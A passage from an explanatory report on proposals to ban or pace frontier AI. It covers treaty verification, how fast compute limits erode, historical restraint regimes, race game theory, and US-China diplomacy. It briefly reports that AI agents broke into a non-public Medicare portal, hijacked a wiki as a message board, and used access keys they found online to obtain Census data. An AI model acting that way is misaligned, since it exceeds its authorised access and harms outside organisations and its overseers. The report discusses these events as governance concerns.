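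Harack and colleagues designed their system on the pessimistic assumption that this sort of training will work well, so they think inspectors must cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues looked only at projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their six layers might catch a conventional training run above the treaty's limit, but they did not design the layers to find a network of tiny sites.

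Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips allowed, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a careful group could disguise its traffic, and a lower chip limit would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. Such a project may be most likely to be discovered through a leak, because it needs many sites and skilled people.

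A model that already exists would be even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the largest open-weight models total about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett says no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone, since even an honest government could not show its rivals that it had kept nothing. This is his main reason for wanting a ban before anyone trains a dangerous model.

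### How quickly a compute limit erodes

How fast the draft treaty's limit would weaken depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* allows what once took

*C* × *g*^*t*.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after five years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that once took 10^24 × 3^5, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a ban on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the figure would be only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

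The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of older models, and newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16-fold to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the data. It measures how much less compute later developers need each year to match an existing ability.

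| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows after five years | Time until it allows what once took 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | What once took 7.6 × 10^24 | 17 years |
| 2-fold | What once took 3.2 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | What once took 2.4 × 10^26 | 6 years |
| 10-fold | What once took 10^29 | 3 years |
| 50-fold | What once took 3.1 × 10^32 | 21 months |

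The fastest rates are unlikely to last for five years, but even the 10-fold rate would be a serious problem. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit to 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single H100 can do in seven hours. At the threefold rate, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take one H100 four months.

Cheaper hardware would add to the problem. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for five years and the compute needed to train a given model also fell threefold each year, the cost of training it would fall almost 1,800-fold. A model that now costs $100 million to train would then cost about $56,000. A treaty could slow the improvement in chips by restricting the factories that make them.

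A ban might also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability more than these measurements suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the network design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. Because its advantage grew with compute, some of the apparent progress in methods came from developers spending more on computing to build larger models. If a treaty stopped models from growing, this part of the progress would stop too. The finding depends on very small experiments, which the paper extrapolates to models about 100,000 times larger.

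A second reason for hope is that the most important algorithmic improvements of the past needed a lot of computing to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Researchers without large clusters might therefore miss the next one.

But better data also explains much of the measured progress, and a ban would do less to stop data from improving. Some of that data comes from distilling stronger models, which in one early case preserved 97% of a model's performance with 3% of the compute. The draft treaty would leave existing models available for distillation. That would help other developers catch up with today's best models, though probably not go far beyond them.

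A limit on training alone has another weakness. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that better methods would build up unused while training runs waited for approval. Someone might steal the methods in the meantime, and progress could come in a sudden burst when training resumed.

The case for a long ban therefore depends on restricting research, which is harder to verify than limits on chips. Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow progress, so the 1.5-fold rate is only an assumption. A single secret advance as large as the transformer would also equal nearly five years of progress at that rate. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. He thinks there are so few that governments would notice if many disappeared into a secret project. However, researchers could move to a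 country that refused to cooperate, and monitoring them will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back other dangerous technologies, and the reasons they succeeded or failed are more useful for judging an AI ban than the number of successes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for an AI ban. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them. Countries joined partly because the treaty promised help with nuclear power, and many already had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Bomb material is also scarce and hard to produce, which makes it easier for inspectors to track, and for now the same is true of AI chips. But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons,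 whereas an AI ban would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, and AI models can be copied, unlike uranium. The treaty also had failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Iraq belonged to the treaty while it ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then gained wider powers to look beyond declared sites, which AI inspectors would need from the beginning.

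The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop one of its most important members, the Soviet Union, from running a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention in the 1970s, then expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check that claim. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and it needs no rare material.

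AI is easier to inspect than biology as long as a dangerous model requires a huge data centre. If the compute needed keeps falling, AI will become harder to inspect, as biology is. Relying too heavily on whistleblowers would also be risky, since thousands of people kept the Soviet bioweapons programme secret for more than fifteen years.

A voluntary pause in genetic engineering worked much better. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and everyone expected the pause to be short. AI also has few leading researchers, but most of them work for companies that compete fiercely, and no major developer followed the 2023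 call for a pause. The biologists also ended their moratorium by adopting containment, with stricter laboratories for riskier experiments, because they had a reasonable idea of how to contain bacteria. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how to contain a superintelligence.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has held since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Dozens of countries prohibit it, though the United States has no national ban, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born. Most people found the idea repugnant, the procedure often failed in animals, and the few who wanted children this way had other options. Hardly anyone had to give up money or power. Many would under an AI ban, although they would give up less if it left useful specialised systems alone. One determined person can still break a strong norm. In 2018 the Chinese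 scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

Mirror bacteria are the closest match to what supporters of an AI ban want, because scientists are trying to stop something that doesn't exist yet. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them and they could spread without natural enemies. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create them unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The appeal has held so far, but it has not been tested much, because the scientists thought the work would take at least a decade and no company earns billions from an early version. Frontier AI companies already earn billions from early versions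 of their technology, and their next model may be only months away.

Among these cases, restraint was easiest when people lost little by accepting it. When it meant giving up military power, restraint depended on inspection and pressure, and still failed in some countries. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that one expert thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. Those treaties offer some encouragement, since, as Barnett points out, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

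### Surveillance and concentrated power

Hodak's objection that a training ban would mean a surveillance state is exaggerated for the treaty's first years. Few individuals own enough chips to be affected, so inspectors would deal mostly with companies, universities and governments. The objection gets stronger as training methods improve. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to one in about 14 months. Governments would then have to choose between watching many more people's computers and restricting more research.

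Officials who monitor AI researchers could use interviews and lie detectors to intimidate people who have done nothing wrong, and a government with a list of every leading AI scientist could stop them from leaving the country. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator. Requiring joint approval matters most for chips that can be disabled remotely, because otherwise whoever held the controls could use the treaty to shut down a political opponent's company or a rival country's economy.

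Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already monitor communications, inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret.

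Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Someone who expects it to take many decades would see the ban as giving governments new powers in exchange for protection against a distant danger. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, narrow laws and public oversight could limit the harm from those powers, but both are harder to guarantee in a one-party state such as China, which the treaty would need to include.

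### Force and threatened sabotage

Only governments can stop a violation that inspectors discover. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows members to go further if these don't work. If a government expelled the inspectors, members might have little time for either. At 40% utilisation, a data centre as large as Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. Preparation and post-training would add to the time a real project needs, but sanctions usually take years to change a government's policy.

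Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. If countries dismantled their AI chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on good inspection and a strong willingness to act against violators. The quick ways to act are cyberattacks, cutting off power and bombing.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that such threats could keep the peace without a treaty. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI and harm everyone. They would therefore sabotage the project, first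 with spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no country would make the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable, the three suggested making clear beforehand how a conflict would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but under the new proposal it would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence that a project was getting too close to a dangerous capability. A data centre training a superintelligence may look exactly like one serving customers, and the crucial advance might be a better method that no satellite could see. A government could therefore wait too long or start a war over a harmless project.

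Sabotage may also only delay a project. If the developer keeps copies of its weights elsewhere, it can repair the damage and continue. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme, although historians disagree about how much the attack caused this. A cyberattack on a training run would be less provocative than an air raid, but the target would probably still try to improve its security and hide its next project.

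Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that states have these weapons whether or not anyone likes the strategy, and that even an imperfect threat may make leaders more cautious. But a threat aimed at whoever pulls ahead might not stop two rivals from advancing together, and a misaligned system would be dangerous whichever of them built it. Inspections would make the threat safer because governments would have less reason to attack on a guess. Without inspections, the best protection against sabotage is to bury data centres, scatter chips and conceal research, which would make a later ban harder to verify.

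## Does competition make restraint impossible?

Even if inspectors could enforce a ban, governments would first have to agree to one. Many people think competition makes agreement impossible, because any company or country that held back would lose to one that didn't. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to state this claim more exactly and show when it is wrong.

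### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraining AI development and racing. In the table, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are only illustrative. If both show restraint, each gets 6. A country that races alone gains a decisive advantage worth 10 and leaves its rival with 2. If both race, neither pulls far ahead and each gets 4.

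| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A does better by racing (10 instead of 6), and if B races, A still does better by racing (4 instead of 2). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both restrained. Promises to restrain don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

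Now suppose that any race, even by one country alone, has a 50% chance of producing a system that nobody can control, in which case everybody gets 0. Every average payoff halves except the one for mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Racing alone is now worth only 5, so A prefers to restrain if it is sure that B will too. If A expects B to race, it should still race, because 2 is better than 1. The countries could end up both restraining or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other.

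In the second game, unlike the first, the race may end in a disaster in which the winner also loses. If *p* is the probability of disaster, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *p*), which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint once *p* is above 40%. A higher *p* also means that each country needs less confidence that the other will restrain. At 50%, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At 80%, a chance of about 9% that B will restrain is enough.

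*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The paper's own model has four variables: how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain everyone is about the technology. Uncertainty matters a great deal in practice because leaders act on the risk they believe in. If country A's leaders put the risk at 50% and country B's put it at zero, B will race whatever A does. A will expect this and race too, so one sceptical government is enough to cause a race.

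Leaders may also overlook a danger that builds up slowly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds. In a single round, two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each, and two who choose the safe one get 1 each, so caution looks pointless. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average. Two who are always unsafe earn 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that they lose everything because of their accumulated risk. Both players therefore do better by being safe once *p* is above about 13%, but the unsafe choice remains tempting in every round. A company that weighs each training run separately could likewise overlook the risk that accumulates across them.

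### How careful a racing team will be

A developer can also race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice with these assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters.
- Chance gives each team a skill level between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
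- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

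The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and suppose both choose a safety level of *s*. If one of them adds a small amount of safety, *d*, it gains *d*/2, because it wins half the time and those wins are now safer. But its chance of winning falls by *d*/*μ*, and each lost win costs it *es*, the difference between winning and watching the rival win. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). With *n* teams, each wins one time in *n*, and the balance is at

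*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1. In the last column each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any skill level | Risk if each team knows its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, according to *Racing to the precipice*. The paper's model uses *μ* for the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, even two complete enemies who don't know their own or each other's capabilities take full precautions, because cutting safety a little seldom changes who wins.

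In the model, information surprisingly adds to the danger. A team that learns it is unskilled can win only by cutting its precautions, and more skilled teams cut theirs to stay ahead of it. If every team's skill is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, so races are most dangerous when the top teams are close. Between complete enemies, with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

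This result may not apply to the inspections that a treaty would need, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements and can use information only to race better. In an assurance game, evidence that a rival is holding back could persuade a country to hold back too. The model also assumes that skipping precautions always saves time. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that in the summer of 2026, when its agents' attacks led it to pause training.

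### What the companies and their staff proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic published a statement on a global slowdown that the participants could verify. *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, signed by Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, among others. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that people could choose to use them later, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

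In their personal comments, the signatories treat the race as an assurance game. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone and that everyone has to coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, which is how players in an assurance game come to trust one another. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

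On 12 September Amodei went further and proposed three steps, which need progressively wider agreement:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
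3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, and it lets the company show rivals that it is keeping any later promise to slow down. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei said that for this reason, some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

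Amodei divided the third step into levels, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

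Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Musk also backed a slowdown, though ABC News reported no similar promise from him about evaluators.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed government approval of models and wanted product liability to restrain AI companies instead. The European Union's strict liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026, so companies may soon find out how much difference liability makes.

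Sacks had a point, because a company that says its own work is dangerous can slow down today. But in either of the games above, a company that slows down alone while its rivals race does worse than if it had raced too. It might also lose its influence over how carefully others build. His challenge is more convincing for precautions that cost little, and Altman had already conceded that those need no new law.

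Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the media scholar David Karpf also dissented. Nvidia sells the chips needed for faster development, so Huang has at least as much financial interest as the executives whom critics accuse of wanting to slow their competitors.

Trump rejected the proposal within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his view that whoever wins with AI wins, which is a short statement of the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei thinks the winner might lose control of what it has built. He and Trump disagree more about how likely that is (*p*) than about how countries behave.

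### What the companies have done since

The first of Amodei's steps has made the most progress. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

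Embedded evaluators could check whether companies were keeping to an agreed limit on how fast their models improve. But the evaluators don't impose a limit themselves, and the main agreement that companies have signed since September does not contain one.

Trump and six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord's backers call it "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,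 project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord may still be useful, because if all six companies keep the same safety promises, none has to worry that its precautions will put it at a disadvantage. But a company could satisfy every audit while developing models as fast as it can. The accord also has no penalty for breaking a promise, so the promises are least likely to hold when a company would gain the most by breaking them.

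OpenAI has slowed down at times, mostly because something went wrong. In late September, it cancelled the launch of an Astra model after one of OpenAI's agents got into a non-public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continues. In October, Anthropic filed to go public. Its new shareholders will have an interest in rapid growth but little control over the company.

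### Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

The usual argument against a US slowdown is that China would keep going and take the lead. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump sees the issue this way and that Congress was too divided in September to force a change. The argument is strongest against a long halt by one country. If the US lead is only a few months, a one-year halt would lose it, and the most capable systems would then belong to a government that American voters and regulators cannot influence.

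Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, considers a milder policy in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, under which companies would run frontier research below its maximum speed but keep selling their existing models. A cap on research computing is one way to do this. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether it would endanger American security. He concludes that it would not, because the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage he considers more important than its few months' lead in research.

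A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. If that is right, it could cut its research speed by up to 47% before the Chinese company began to gain on it. These figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute. In that case, the slower research would need only 29% of the company's research compute, leaving the rest for safety and security.

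The compute advantage would also let the US run about nine times as many model copies as China, even if Chinese models were just as good. These copies could work across the economy or, if necessary, defend against Chinese attacks.

Parrack adds that pacing might barely slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and obtained US Census data with access keys they found online. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. If a steadier pace prevented some of these problems, the US might lose no time. Pacing would also allow time to protect American laboratories from spies. Without that protection, a rival could steal much of their lead overnight.

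Other estimates of the compute advantage are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of 10 to 1. But RAND points out that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with much less compute could therefore train one very good model if it concentrated its resources. The main disadvantages would be that fewer people could use the model and its researchers could try fewer new ideas.

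Parrack considers three serious objections. One is that China might pool its compute while the US could not, and antitrust law makes pooling harder for American companies. If American compute were divided equally among five companies, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. By the square-root rule, each would do research about 1.3 times as fast as that project and could slow by about a quarter without falling behind.

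Export controls might also fail. Smuggled chips already provide a large share of China's AI computing power. If China's total doubled, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The US would still have a large advantage, but much less room to slow down safely.

The US might also lose its lead by accident. Suppose it is six months ahead, the two countries are now progressing equally fast, and the US slows to half speed. If China continues at its present rate, it catches up in a year. The US could speed up again before then, but only if it noticed in time, and a secret Chinese project might be hard to see. This is a good reason to decide beforehand what evidence would end a slowdown.

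However, China would probably slow too, because its developers learn from American models. *America First*, an essay written after a release by the Chinese company Moonshot, finds it "very plausible" that pacing American capabilities would also slow open-weight models elsewhere. It adds that companies can delay making new abilities public without slowing their internal work nearly as much. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also thinks limits on American companies would slow China.

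The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which nobody knows precisely. If it were 40%, halving the American pace in the example would slow China by 20%, and China would catch up after 20 months instead of 12. Copying would delay the loss of the lead but not prevent it, unless American companies were also faster at research, as Parrack believes they are. If the US lost patience after a few months, an agreement to slow down would also have less time to fail.

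These calculations favour a moderate slowdown over a halt. They don't cover superintelligence that escapes control, because Parrack considers only the balance between the two countries. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system would probably kill everyone will care little about which country builds it first, and will value a lead mainly for the time it gives to work on safety.

### What China has said

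China's public position is more favourable to safety measures than the American argument often assumes. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk. It also opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct the supply of AI technology, and China sees American chip controls as doing this. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi Jinping said again during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

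Statements like these commit China to very little. Its companies continue to build frontier models, and a country can call for human control and still develop AI as fast as possible. But the statements make it harder to claim that Chinese leaders would refuse any agreement, and no American government has tested that claim by offering to slow down if China does.

An offer of equal restraint might also look unequal to China. If both countries slowed their research by half, the US would still have about nine times as much AI to put to work. The chip controls that give the US room to slow down thus also give China a reason to refuse. Anthropic expects the opposite. In an essay about two possible versions of 2028, it argues that the US is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it has kept its compute advantage. This is partly plausible, since a country that expects to lose a race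 has more reason to want the race slowed. Such a country would probably want some of the technology's benefits too, as countries without nuclear weapons did when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The incident channel and "minimum guardrails"

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, in talks that Xinhua called candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, after Xi's visit to the White House, both governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Wu reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered such steps important.

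The two official announcements differ mainly in one term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so neither announcement singles out the systems that supporters of prevention want to ban.

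If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, an incident channel could let Washington explain before Beijing retaliated. Hearing directly about each other's failures could also make both governments take the danger more seriously. But the channel would not reveal whether either country was restraining its AI development. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles.

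Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda before the leaders met again in November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and other reports of his speech. This is close to the middle level of Amodei's plan, although exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

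On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met. If the guardrails cover only uses that neither country wants, such as helping terrorists to make pathogens, agreement should be easy. A limit on recursive self-improvement would require each government to give up something it wants and trust that its rival had done the same, and neither has announced talks on one.

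## What would slowing down achieve, short of stopping?

A slowdown reduces the danger only if people use the extra time well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) divides safe development into three abilities: building more capable AI safely (safety progress), judging how dangerous a given step would be (risk evaluation), and slowing or redirecting development when safety requires it (capability restraint). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

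Restraint depends on safety research and risk assessment. A delay achieves little if safety researchers make no progress during it, and without some way to judge risk, nobody can sensibly decide when to slow down or speed up again. But safety research also depends on restraint, because it takes time even if AI systems do most of it. A company that trains its next model too soon may not have the safeguards it needs.

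### What a year of delay has to achieve

Carlsmith supports restraint only while its benefits outweigh the harm of waiting. Like Bostrom, he counts the people who die while the world waits for a safe superintelligence, and he adds the risk of a catastrophe from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic. He puts an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's future at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much future generations count. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore objects to waiting for a formal proof of safety, because the delay needed for the last small reduction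 in risk might do more harm than good.

A slowdown may also be hard to keep up for long, because training methods keep improving. Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half, if methods improve at close to the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use. At the tenfold yearly rate in Epoch AI's more recent estimate, these times fall to one and two years. Carlsmith thinks an international limit on compute could work for a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

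The length of a slowdown affects what people could do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to make humans more intelligent first, so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore mainly help alignment research, especially research done by AI systems, so it has to leave safety researchers with good models and plenty of compute.

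### Approval by safety case

Carlsmith wants governments to be able both to stop development ("red-lighting") and to approve the next step once it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). Within one country, each company would submit a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could not legally continue until a neutral outside body had certified that the case met clear standards.

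On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would move some way towards this. It has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
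4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier.

In September, Amodei had asked companies to admit evaluators voluntarily, and the new proposal would make this compulsory. It would also let the government, following a defined procedure, block a training run or a company's internal use of a model, as well as a public release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's further conditions that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

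Lifland belongs to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The group supports the first three principles and thinks the government should have the power to block models, but it doubts that this is the right way to control the pace. His colleague Alek Westover gives two main reasons in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026).

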